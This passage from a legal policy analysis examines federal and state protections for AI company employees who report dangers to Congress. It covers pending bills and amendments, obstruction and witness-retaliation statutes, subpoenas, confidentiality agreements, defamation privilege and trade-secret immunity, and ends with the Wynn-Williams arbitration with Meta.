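The first of these arguments goes somewhat too far. The bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the worker would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But even a reasonable belief may be hard to show, because an engineer who sees a dangerous test result may not know what executives did about it. The engineer has a strong case if executives hid the result, but if they added a filter and scheduled a review, the company could say that it was dealing with the problem. An engineer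 who called a senator on the day of the test would be in the weakest position, because the company would barely have had time to respond.

Employers have a reasonable argument for some condition of this kind. AI companies test models to find dangerous abilities and fix them before release. Without the condition, a worker could take an alarming result to Congress while colleagues were already fixing the problem. New York's rule that workers must generally tell a supervisor first also addresses this concern, and is easier to follow than a rule that depends on the quality of the company's response. Gitau and colleagues would simply delete the phrase.

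### The other proposed amendments

#### Outside evaluators

AI companies let outside organizations test their models, sometimes without paying them. A researcher at one of these organizations might discover that the AI company had published only its favorable results. The bill would bar the researcher's employer from retaliating, but the AI company does not employ or pay the researcher. The company could cut off the researcher's access or press the organization to remove the researcher from the project.

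Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence that person's work through a contract. However, evaluators depend on voluntary access, so a company that feared lawsuits might admit fewer of them unless the law also required outside testing.

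#### Equity

The bill doubles back pay but does not specify whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer earned the median and half of it was equity, double back pay for one year would be about $557,000 without equity and $1.1 million with it.

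They think the bill would probably let workers recover vested equity and might cover unvested equity too, but they found little case law and no settled rule. Their amendment would expressly include equity in back pay. An employer could object that a private company's shares are hard to value and that doubling an uncertain figure could produce a windfall. Courts could reduce that problem by using a recent share sale or an expert valuation. Leaving equity out would undercompensate the senior staff who are likely to know most about a company's models.

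#### Visas

Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, such as the H-1B. If they are dismissed, they may have to leave the country, and a later award of back pay would not undo that. Under the amendment, withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because of a disclosure would count as retaliation. The Department of Homeland Security would let the worker stay and work for up to two years, and could renew that permission while the complaint was pending.

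The worker would get this help after a credible showing of retaliation, without having to win the case first. Skeptics could object that this would encourage weak complaints from people who were about to lose their visas anyway. The requirement for documents showing both the disclosure and the employer's response would screen out only some of these complaints.

#### A ban on impeding reports

The bill would stop a company from using a contract to remove a worker's rights, but would still let the company keep using a misleading contract. An employee who reads that all information about models is confidential may never learn that an exception exists. Gitau and colleagues would forbid employers to impede or discourage protected disclosures, including through confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements that a worker could reasonably understand as a ban. They take the idea from Rule 21F-17,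 which lets the SEC act against such agreements without proof that they silenced a particular employee.

Companies would probably have to review old contracts and add exceptions for reports to Congress and regulators. They have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but a clear exception would leave the rest of a confidentiality agreement in place. Of all the amendments, this one would most help workers who have not yet decided whether to speak.

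#### Public disclosure as a last resort

S. 1792 does not protect a worker who goes to the press. The amendment would do so if the worker had already reported the problem and nobody had acted adequately within a reasonable time, if they reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. It would not cover classified information.

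The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects some disclosures by federal employees to the press, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), although Gitau and colleagues describe direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in the United States. Protecting such disclosures would still be a large step for private-sector law. The stronger objection is that a public warning could itself do harm. A newspaper report that a particular model gives good advice on explosives could lead terrorists to that model, even if nothing in the report was classified.

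The amendment would also make congressional offices' responses matter more. Offices have no duty to act on a disclosure, and if one ignored an engineer for months, that might help establish the engineer's right to go public.

#### Smaller changes and penalties

The paper also proposes:

- protection for reporting violations of state AI laws, such as California's SB 53, and for reporting to state regulators;
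- protection for helping a colleague make a disclosure, and for refusing an order that the worker reasonably believes is illegal;
- a presumption that punishment within 90 days of a disclosure is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise;
- court orders to protect workers while their cases continue;
- fines for companies of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate.

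Employers could object that a worker who expected to be fired might make a disclosure just to trigger the 90-day presumption. The court orders would overlap with the aviation procedures, which already allow the Labor Department to order reinstatement early in a case. The court orders could still be useful, because courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the department's early orders.

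The penalties are the part of the bill most likely to provoke opposition. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined $50 million for one violation. The proposed maximum prison term is one year, or five if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill exists largely to protect such disclosures, the longer maximum would apply to many ordinary cases.

None of the amendments would add congressional staff to the list of recipients.

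### The defense bill amendment

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Grassley does not chair. It had not advanced by June 2026, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. That month Grassley and Coons tried to attach its protections to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Their amendment, S.Amdt. 6115, was one of more than 200 that the Congressional Record (2026) lists for 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", a routine step that keeps an amendment available for a later vote. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those of S. 1792, which suggests that it also names members and committees of Congress as protected recipients. Sayidali and colleagues also say the amendment adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

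The amendment then lost its most direct route into law. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in September that the House had passed its defense bill 216–212, but that an attempt to bring the Senate's bill, S. 4784, to the floor had failed on a 50–46 vote. Senators therefore could not vote on amendments to the bill. POGO noted that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the version its Armed Services Committee had written.

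*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that Senate version with the House bill in mid-October. The failed vote did not rule out the amendment, because negotiators can add provisions that never had a floor vote. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the final defense bill contains the amendment.

### The Great American AI Act draft

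Obernolte also worked on a much broader proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June, would regulate the developers of the most advanced models and includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues give it qualified credit for protecting reports inside and outside the company, but consider S. 1792 the strongest of the proposals. Their description leaves unclear whether the draft names Congress as a protected recipient, because a law can protect outside reports without protecting reports to Congress, as Dodd-Frank does.

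In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the draft. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It is unclear whether it keeps the draft's whistleblower clauses.

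Even without them, the FRONTIER Act could make S. 1792 more useful. A company that hid an incident it had a duty to report would be breaking federal law, so an employee could report that violation without having to show that the company failed to respond to a danger. But the FRONTIER Act would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If those standards displaced state whistleblower laws, insiders could lose some of the few protections they have.

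In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Committees had approved 11 other AI measures over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

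AI safety groups also put other demands ahead of whistleblower protection. The president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed S. 1792 when Grassley introduced it. But in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the group and others set out binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for state laws as their minimum for a federal AI law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They listed whistleblower protection among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

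The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse then unless Congress passes them first. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that lapses.

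## Criminal law against obstructing Congress or punishing its witnesses

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give a fired worker a claim against the employer. Federal criminal law already applies to every employer, including privately held companies with no government contracts, but it protects congressional investigations much better than it protects witnesses' jobs.

Three sections of Title 18 of the U.S. Code matter most. Section 1505 protects congressional inquiries, section 1512 forbids tampering with witnesses and evidence, and section 1513 forbids retaliation.

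| Provision | Forbidden conduct | What it protects | Longest usual prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1505 | Obstructing or trying to influence an inquiry, either corruptly or by threats or force | An inquiry by the House, the Senate, a committee or a joint committee | 5 years |
| 1512(b) | Threatening, corruptly persuading or misleading someone in order to affect testimony or keep evidence back | Official proceedings | 20 years |
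| 1512(c) | Corruptly destroying, altering or hiding evidence, or "otherwise" obstructing | Official proceedings | 20 years |
| 1512(d) | Harassing someone and so discouraging a person from testifying | Official proceedings | 3 years |
| 1513(b) | Injuring someone or damaging tangible property in retaliation, or threatening to | Evidence given in official proceedings, or information about a federal crime given to a law enforcement officer | 20 years |
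| 1513(e) | Any harmful act in retaliation, including interference with a job | Truthful information about a possible federal crime given to a law enforcement officer | 10 years |

Section 1515 of the U.S. Code defines "official proceeding" to include "a proceeding before the Congress". It also defines "corruptly", as used in section 1505, to mean with an improper purpose, and gives lying and withholding documents as examples.

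Suppose a Senate committee schedules a hearing on the explosives test. A manager who tells the engineer that testifying will end the engineer's career violates section 1512(b), which forbids using threats to prevent testimony. A manager who deletes the test report to keep it from the committee violates section 1512(c). If the manager persuades a colleague to give the committee a false account, prosecutors could charge the manager under section 1505 or 1512(b).

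An AI company can still hire lawyers to prepare its employees for a congressional hearing, because section 1515 exempts genuine legal representation. A manager charged under section 1512 has a defense if they can prove that they acted lawfully and wanted only to encourage truthful testimony.

Section 1512 can apply before anyone has scheduled a hearing. But in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), which concerned section 1512(b), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have had a particular proceeding in mind. A routine policy of deleting old test data would not be enough for a conviction.

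### What *Fischer* changed

The Supreme Court narrowed one part of section 1512 in 2024. Prosecutors had charged Joseph Fischer over the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, which interrupted Congress as it certified the presidential election. They relied on section 1512(c)(2), which punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". The Justice Department had used this provision in at least 355 January 6 cases, as Pompilio (2024) reported in *Supreme Court Rules in Fischer v. U.S.*

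In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the provision covers only acts that impair, or attempt to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding. The majority reasoned that "otherwise" takes its meaning from the list of ways to tamper with evidence that precedes it. The dissenting justices thought Congress had intended the provision as a catchall.

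The decision matters little to an insider whose employer tampers with evidence. The provision still covers forged evidence and interference with testimony, and the Court did not narrow the separate bans on destroying documents and on threatening or harassing witnesses. But prosecutors can no longer use the provision to charge someone who disrupts a hearing without affecting the evidence. If a company hired people to shout down a hearing, prosecutors would have to use other laws, such as section 1505, which carries a much shorter maximum sentence.

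### Why firing a witness is usually not a crime

Now suppose that nobody threatens the engineer, but the company fires them the day after they testify to the committee. Section 1513(b) covers retaliation for testimony to Congress only if it involves bodily injury or damage to tangible property, which does not include a salary or an unvested stock grant.

The definition of bodily injury includes illness and pain, "no matter how temporary", so a prosecutor could argue that the dismissal made the engineer ill. A court would probably reject that argument, because Congress dealt with harm to a person's livelihood separately, in section 1513(e).

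Section 1513(e) does cover dismissal, but only for giving information to a law enforcement officer. The term covers federal officials, and people acting for the government, who have legal authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. An FBI agent plainly qualifies. A committee investigator is also a federal employee but might not qualify, because committees investigate to write laws and oversee the government. The Supreme Court said in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency".

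The engineer could tell both the FBI and the committee, but that would help only if the company fired the engineer for the report to the FBI. The information would also have to concern a possible federal crime, such as lying to investors about the test, and not just a danger.

The Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Congress* (2010) reads section 1513(e) even more narrowly, as covering only court witnesses in criminal cases. The statute's text requires only that someone give information to a law enforcement officer, not that there be a court case. On either reading, the section does not cover testimony to a committee.

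Until 1982, section 1505 punished anyone who injured a congressional witness "in his person or property" because of their testimony, which might have covered a dismissal. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), the Supreme Court held that similar words in a civil rights law protecting federal court witnesses allowed an at-will employee to sue over the loss of his job. But Congress had already removed the words from section 1505 in the 1982 act that created section 1513, which uses the narrower phrase "tangible property". When Congress added section 1513(e) in 2002, it protected people's livelihoods but left out congressional witnesses. Congress could close the gap by adding testimony in an official proceeding to that subsection.

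A dismissal can still be a crime if the committee's inquiry is open and the company's purpose is to stop the engineer from cooperating further or to frighten colleagues out of testifying. Prosecutors could then use section 1505 or section 1512, but they would have to prove that purpose beyond a reasonable doubt. That would be hard if the company said it had fired the engineer for copying files. Under civil laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley, the engineer would only have to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal.

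### A private conversation with one member

These laws protect a call to a single senator's office less than they protect a hearing. Section 1505 covers inquiries by the House, the Senate or their committees, so it does not cover one senator's own inquiry.

In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), a federal appeals court held that section 1505 can protect a committee investigation that the committee has not formally authorized. The investigation must be a legitimate use of the committee's authority, on a subject within its responsibilities. A call between the engineer and committee investigators looking into AI testing could therefore be part of a protected inquiry, even if the committee has not voted to open one.

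Section 1512 is harder to apply to early conversations. Several courts have required an official proceeding to be more formal than a "mere investigation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024). A private talk with a senator would almost certainly not qualify. But section 1512(b) could apply if a manager learned of the talk, expected a hearing to follow and threatened the engineer to prevent them from testifying, even if no hearing had been scheduled.

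These criminal laws give an engineer the least protection against retaliation for a private conversation with a senator. Even a physical attack would fall outside section 1513(b) if the attacker were punishing only that conversation, although state assault laws would still apply.

### How often prosecutors bring these cases

Prosecutions under section 1505 had been relatively few when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in 2010, and most concerned federal agencies, not Congress. The congressional cases mainly involve people who lied to a committee or tried to stop its work.

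In *Mitchell*, two Maryland politicians had taken $50,000 from Wedtech, a defense contractor that a House committee was investigating. Their uncle chaired the committee, and they tried to use that relationship to obstruct the investigation. The appeals court upheld their obstruction convictions.

A jury convicted John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, of obstructing Congress and lying to it about the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted money to Nicaraguan rebels. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1991, partly because it found the word "corruptly" in section 1505 too vague to cover false statements made directly to Congress. Congress added the current definition of "corruptly" in 1996.

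The case closest to an AI company's situation involved David Rainey, a BP executive whom prosecutors accused of withholding higher estimates of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill from a House subcommittee. The trial judge dismissed the obstruction charge because section 1505 mentions committees but not subcommittees. The government appealed, and a 2014 opinion by Judge Higginson restored the charge. The trial judge dismissed it again in 2015, after members of Congress and their staff resisted giving evidence for the defense. A jury then acquitted Rainey of a separate charge of lying to investigators. The case shows that Congress's own legal privileges can make it harder to prosecute an executive who misleads it.

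Roger Stone's case shows how the law against witness tampering can apply to congressional witnesses. Stone, an adviser to Donald Trump, lied to the House Intelligence Committee about his contacts concerning WikiLeaks. He also pressed a radio host, Randy Credico, not to contradict him before the committee. In 2019 a jury convicted Stone of obstruction, false statements and witness tampering, and a judge then sentenced him to 40 months in prison. President Trump commuted the sentence before Stone began serving it, and later pardoned him.

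None of these defendants was an employer who had fired a congressional witness. Prosecutions for retaliation of any kind are uncommon. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a data project at Syracuse University, counted 16 prosecutions and 12 convictions under section 1513 of the U.S. Code from the start of fiscal year 2026 through March. These figures cover all witnesses and informants, including those in ordinary criminal trials.

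### Who decides, and why the worker cannot sue

Congress can refer a suspected crime to the Justice Department but cannot prosecute it. Even when a chamber votes to hold someone in contempt for defying a subpoena, the executive branch decides in practice whether to prosecute. The contempt statute gives the US attorney a duty to take the case to a grand jury, but it is unsettled whether that duty is binding, and an indictment cannot go forward without a government lawyer's signature.

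The Justice Department has used this discretion both to prosecute and to decline. The House voted to hold four former Trump aides in contempt for defying the committee investigating the January 6 attack. The department prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who each served four months in prison in 2024, but declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino. In September 2025, days after President Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act, prosecutors charged former FBI director James Comey with lying to a Senate committee and obstructing it. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment held her post unlawfully. An insider therefore cannot assume that politics will play no part in the decision to prosecute.

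The insider generally cannot sue under these laws either. They provide for fines and prison, not reinstatement or back pay. A related law, section 1514, lets government lawyers seek a court order against harassment, but it covers victims and witnesses in federal criminal cases.

The one indirect route to a private suit is through racketeering law. Violations of sections 1512 and 1513 can count as racketeering, and a person whose business or property is harmed by a pattern of racketeering can sue for triple damages. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim by a former tax employee of S. C. Johnson who said the company had retaliated against him for reporting tax fraud to federal authorities. He later lost on other grounds. An engineer who told only a committee would have more difficulty, because a dismissal for that disclosure does not violate section 1513.

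### What the insider must not do

The same body of law can also expose an insider to prosecution. Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the federal government about something material, meaning capable of influencing its decision. The speaker does not have to be under oath. For Congress, the law covers certain administrative matters and any "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, so an interview with committee investigators can qualify. A first call to a senator's aide is less likely to qualify, but an insider would be unwise to rely on that.

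Section 1001 does not punish an honest mistake, such as the engineer misremembering the date of the explosives test. It could apply if the engineer claims to have seen a report that they only heard about from a colleague, and correcting the claim later would not undo the offense. The safest course is to separate what the engineer saw from what they heard or inferred.

Perjury requires a false statement under oath that the witness does not believe. Prosecutors generally need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and corroborating evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury. Such an answer could still violate section 1505, because the definition of "corruptly" for that section includes making a misleading statement. Perjury and violations of section 1001 usually carry up to five years in prison.

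Refusing to cooperate can also be a crime. Under section 192 of Title 2, a person Congress has summoned commits contempt by deliberately failing to appear, withholding documents it has demanded or refusing to answer a relevant question. The penalty is one to twelve months in prison and a fine. Courts have applied the law to witnesses who came without a subpoena, so an insider who volunteers to testify about one test may not be free to refuse questions about others.

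A witness who refuses to answer can be convicted only if the question was relevant to the inquiry, the committee followed its own rules, and it considered any objection and made clear that it had rejected it. Witnesses can also refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, unless they receive immunity. That could matter to an engineer who helped build the dangerous model or copied documents without permission. Legal advice is less protected, because a committee does not have to recognize attorney-client privilege unless its rules or the Constitution require it to.

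## Confidentiality agreements, arbitration and the difference a subpoena makes

A committee can issue a "friendly subpoena" to someone who already wants to testify, so that the threat of contempt makes the testimony count as compelled by law. Insiders want one because a company can sue over a disclosure that breaks no criminal law, claiming breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, defamation, or breach of the duty of loyalty that employees owe their employer. The company can also cancel equity or stop severance payments, often without going to court.

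How well an insider can resist depends partly on how the information reached Congress.

| Company's claim | Volunteered information | Invited interview | Subpoenaed testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Uncertain; the insider must show that public policy outweighs the agreement | Stronger, especially after a specific written request | Strongest, because refusing to testify can be a crime |
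| Trade-secret theft | Immunity for a confidential report made solely about a suspected violation of law | The same immunity | The same immunity, which does not fit public testimony; the insider would also argue that the law compelled the disclosure |
| Breach of loyalty | Depends on whether the danger outweighs the duty of secrecy | Somewhat stronger | Strong for the testimony, weak for documents taken earlier |
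| Defamation | Privileged if the insider spoke in order to inform Congress | Privileged if related to the committee's work | Privileged if related to the committee's work |
| Loss of equity or severance | The insider usually has to sue to recover it | The same | The same, with a better argument that the penalty is void |

### How an insider gets a friendly subpoena

House Rule XI lets a committee or subcommittee vote to issue a subpoena, or delegate that power to its chair. Senate committees set their own procedures, and some require either the ranking member's consent or a vote. An insider who has spoken only to minority staff may need the majority's help to get a subpoena.

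The insider's lawyer usually starts by telling the committee's lawyers that the client would testify but has signed a confidentiality agreement. The lawyer describes the subject in general terms, without revealing the secrets. If the chair agrees, the committee drafts a subpoena for testimony, documents or both, and the lawyer accepts it for the client. The subpoena should cover everything the client expects to discuss, because a company could argue that any disclosure beyond its scope was voluntary.

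Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, but only after the signer notifies the company. That notice identifies the witness and gives the company time to object, but the company has little chance of blocking a congressional subpoena in court. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from suits over their legislative acts, bars courts from interfering with a subpoena that serves a legitimate legislative purpose.

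### Breach of contract

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A subpoenaed witness has the simplest public policy argument, because enforcing a confidentiality agreement would punish the witness for obeying the law.

An employee who discloses information to Congress without a subpoena has to argue that Congress's need for it outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court barred a company from enforcing settlement terms that stopped employees from talking to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination. The engineer who volunteers the explosives result could argue that the same principle protects reports to Congress. The company could reply that the commission, unlike a senator's aide who takes a call, has a duty to enforce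 a particular law and depends on workers' evidence to do it.

A 2026 decision gives witnesses stronger protection. Tatiana Spottiswoode had worked for Afiniti, a technology company whose employment contracts required confidential arbitration. She accused its chief executive, Zia Chishti, of harassment and assault, and an arbitrator ruled for her in 2019. A protective order forbade her to disclose materials from the case, including the ruling. In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed her to testify about a bill to end forced arbitration of harassment and assault claims. A year after the hearing, Chishti wrote to a committee member disputing her account. The committee's chairman, Jerrold Nadler, then asked her for the ruling, and she supplied it. Chishti sued for defamation and breach of contract.

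Writing for the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit in *Chishti v. Spottiswoode*, Judge Rogers (2026) rejected both claims. The protective order covered the arbitration's documents, not the underlying facts, so most of the alleged breaches were not breaches. As for the remaining one, which concerned the copy of the ruling, the court held that the privilege protecting legislative witnesses from defamation suits also barred the contract claim. Otherwise, Spottiswoode could not have answered an attack on her testimony without being sued over the same alleged harm to Chishti's reputation.

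Nadler had asked for the ruling by letter, so the decision helps people who answer a written request as well as subpoenaed witnesses. But it applied District of Columbia law and tied its holding to the circumstances of the case. An AI company suing over a lost secret could argue that its harm was not reputational. It might also sue outside the District. California's privilege also covers legislative proceedings, but as Rogers noted, a federal appeals court applying California law has refused to extend the related litigation privilege to a contract claim when doing so would not have served the privilege's purpose.

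Spottiswoode's lawyer once tweeted that a subpoena "would trump any NDAs" (nondisclosure agreements). The decision in *Chishti* is narrower than that. Insiders also still face a risk in the conversations that lead to a subpoena, because anything they reveal to obtain one is disclosed voluntarily. Chishti alleged that Spottiswoode had disclosed confidential material to obtain a subpoena. The court rejected the allegation because Chishti offered no facts to support it, and did not decide whether such a disclosure would be protected.

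### Defamation and the right to petition

The privilege against defamation suits is older and better established. Most courts follow the rule that a legislative witness cannot be liable for a defamatory statement that has "some relation to the proceeding", whether the witness makes it at the hearing or in preliminary communications. The privilege is absolute, so it protects even a statement made out of spite.

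Unsolicited information has to pass a stricter test. In 1980 a manager at Sun Company, an oil company, sent the Congressional Research Service a memo about a fuel-saving device. The memo called the device's promoter, Sherwood Webster, "an unethical lawyer", and Webster sued for libel. Judge Tamm (1984), in *Webster v. Sun Company, Inc*, held that an unsolicited statement has the privilege only if it meets two conditions:

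- the sender would not have made it except to inform the legislature about a subject within its jurisdiction;
- it has some relation to the legislative business it addresses.

The appeals court sent the case back because the manager had testified that he wanted to show a business contact that Sun had not ignored the device. The trial court then found that he had acted both to inform Congress's researchers and to serve himself. In 1986 the appeals court ruled that these mixed motives were enough for the privilege to apply. An engineer who resents a missed promotion can therefore still have the privilege if informing Congress was a real reason for the call.

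It can be hard to tell whether information was invited or volunteered. The researcher who received the memo had already said that the device impressed him and that he was surprised Sun had shown so little interest. Judge Kenneth Starr, dissenting, thought these remarks made the memo a response to an inquiry. The majority called it unsolicited because nobody had asked for it. An insider can avoid this dispute by asking the committee to put its questions in writing.

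Absolute privilege can be hard on the people accused. Committee staff refused Chishti's request to present evidence against Spottiswoode's account, and he resigned as chief executive two days after she testified. He had already lost the arbitration, but even a person falsely accused before a committee would have no claim for damages. Courts accept this because the fear of a lawsuit could keep honest witnesses from testifying, and because lying to a committee can be a crime.

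The First Amendment right to petition the government adds less protection than its wording suggests. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), a candidate for US attorney sued a man for libel after he wrote to President Reagan opposing the candidate. The Supreme Court held that the right to petition did not give the letter writer absolute immunity. The First Amendment doesn't automatically cancel private promises of confidentiality either. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Court allowed a source to seek damages from newspapers that had broken a promise not to name him. Petitioners can still get procedural help in some places. In California, for example, someone sued over statements to a legislature can ask a court to dismiss the suit early, and the company must show that it will probably win to keep the suit alive.

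Neither the witness privilege nor a subpoena covers what an insider tells reporters afterward. Tamm wrote that the privilege does not extend to people outside the legislature. The court in *Chishti* analyzed the press interviews and tweets separately, and dismissed the claims based on them because the statements were either opinion or fair reports of an official proceeding. An engineer who accurately repeats public testimony and identifies it as the source is in a similar position, but one who gives a newspaper new details about the explosives test is not.

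### Trade secrets and the duty of loyalty

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 gives insiders immunity under every federal and state trade secret law, but only if they disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or a "Federal, State, or local government official". They must also do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The section does not define "official". A senator is a government official in the ordinary sense, and the federal bribery law expressly counts members of Congress as public officials. A company could argue that agencies, not legislators, handle reports of violations, but this argument is weaker because congressional committees also investigate lawbreaking. The section also covers disclosures made "directly or indirectly", which should help an engineer who gives the information to an aide to pass on to the senator.

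The immunity in section 1833(b) is harder to use for lawful dangers, because the explosives result alone may not point to any violation. The engineer could still use it to report a lie to investors about the test. But the word "solely" creates a further risk for anyone who also asks the senator for new legislation, because the company could say the disclosure had two purposes. Section 1833(b) may not allow mixed motives, although the privilege in *Webster* does.

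The immunity requires that a disclosure be made in confidence, so it does not fit testimony at a televised hearing, even under subpoena. The engineer would have to rely on the witness privilege and argue that a disclosure compelled by law is not misappropriation, which makes a closed interview safer.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer, who was considering claims against the company. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because the employee had not yet proved the facts that would give him immunity. Section 1833(b) applies only to trade secret law, so a contract claim over the same disclosure can continue. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy that the agreements cite. An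 employer that does not can still sue the employee, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from them under the federal trade secret law.

Criminal prosecution for ordinary trade-secret theft is less likely, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended an economic benefit for someone other than the secret's owner, and an engineer who only warns Congress does not intend one.

The duty of loyalty is less rigid. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a summary of the law that courts often consult, an employee may reveal confidential information to protect a more important interest of their own or of a third person. It gives the example of a crime by the employer, but the principle could also cover people a bomber might kill. The engineer would still have to persuade a court that telling Congress was a reasonable way to protect those people.

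### Documents taken before the subpoena

If someone takes documents unlawfully, a later subpoena for them does not make the taking lawful. The meatpacker Iowa Beef Processors (IBP) had a long dispute with Hughes Bagley, a former vice president, whom it accused of taking company papers in 1975. A House small-business subcommittee later began investigating alleged price-fixing in the meat industry and subpoenaed Bagley in October 1978.

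A court order already restricted the use of IBP's confidential documents to certain lawsuits. According to the Eighth Circuit's *Iowa Beef Processors, Inc. v. Bagley* (1978), the subcommittee also subpoenaed documents from two other people, Hawkins and Cochrane, including some covered by that order. They asked the trial court to dissolve the order, and the court lifted part of it. The appeals court reversed that decision, and Judge Henley directed the trial court to reinstate the order in full. The congressional subpoenas had not removed the restrictions by themselves. The wider litigation, *In re IBP Confidential Business Documents Litigation*, was still producing appeals in 1985 and 1986, a decade after the alleged taking.

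Courts also look at how much an insider took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of data while preparing a fraud claim on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's contract claim against her. It left open whether public policy can ever excuse such copying, but said an employee making that argument would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary. An engineer who copied one test report would have a much better case than one who copied a shared drive.

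### The arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Chishti brought his claims in open court, where judges decided how far the legislative privilege reached. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took its claim against Sarah Wynn-Williams to private arbitration.

Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in August 2017. Her *Complaint* (2026) against Meta alleges that she lost 13,167 unvested shares, now worth about $8 million, when she was fired. Two weeks after the firing, she signed a severance agreement that sent disputes to arbitration and banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company. The ban itself contained no exception for Congress. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she signed under duress,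 because she would otherwise have lost her health coverage and the chance to recover more than $300,000 in business expenses.

Sarah Wynn-Williams filed complaints with the SEC in April 2024 and the Justice Department in March 2025, and took her concerns to Congress. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out that March. She alleges that Facebook's leaders were ready to give the Chinese Communist Party access to users' data, directed advertising at teenagers when they felt worthless, and neglected hate speech in Myanmar before the killings there. Meta calls the book false and disparaging.

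Meta asked for emergency arbitration on 7 March 2025. The hearing took place four days later without Wynn-Williams. Her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says that Meta had sent notice only to an email address it knew she no longer used. On 12 March the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, barred her from promoting the book and from disparaging Meta, whether or not she believed her comments were true, according to The Washington Times (2025). He ruled that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The order did not bind her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

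On 9 April, while the order was in force, Wynn-Williams testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. She told the senators that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence as early as 2015. Her testimony and book prompted further Senate inquiries, including a letter from Grassley to Mark Zuckerberg that May about her allegations of sexual harassment.

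Sarah Wynn-Williams's lawsuit says Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged violation of the agreement, Ortutay (2026) reported in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*. Her Senate testimony does not appear to be among the alleged violations. The complaint says she never mentioned Meta or the book at any of the appearances for which the company wants penalties, which cannot be true of the Senate hearing. One of those appearances was at the Hay Festival in Britain in 2026, where she sat on a panel without speaking. Meta may take a stricter view of foreign legislatures, since it barred her from any engagement with the UK Parliament, according to Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*.

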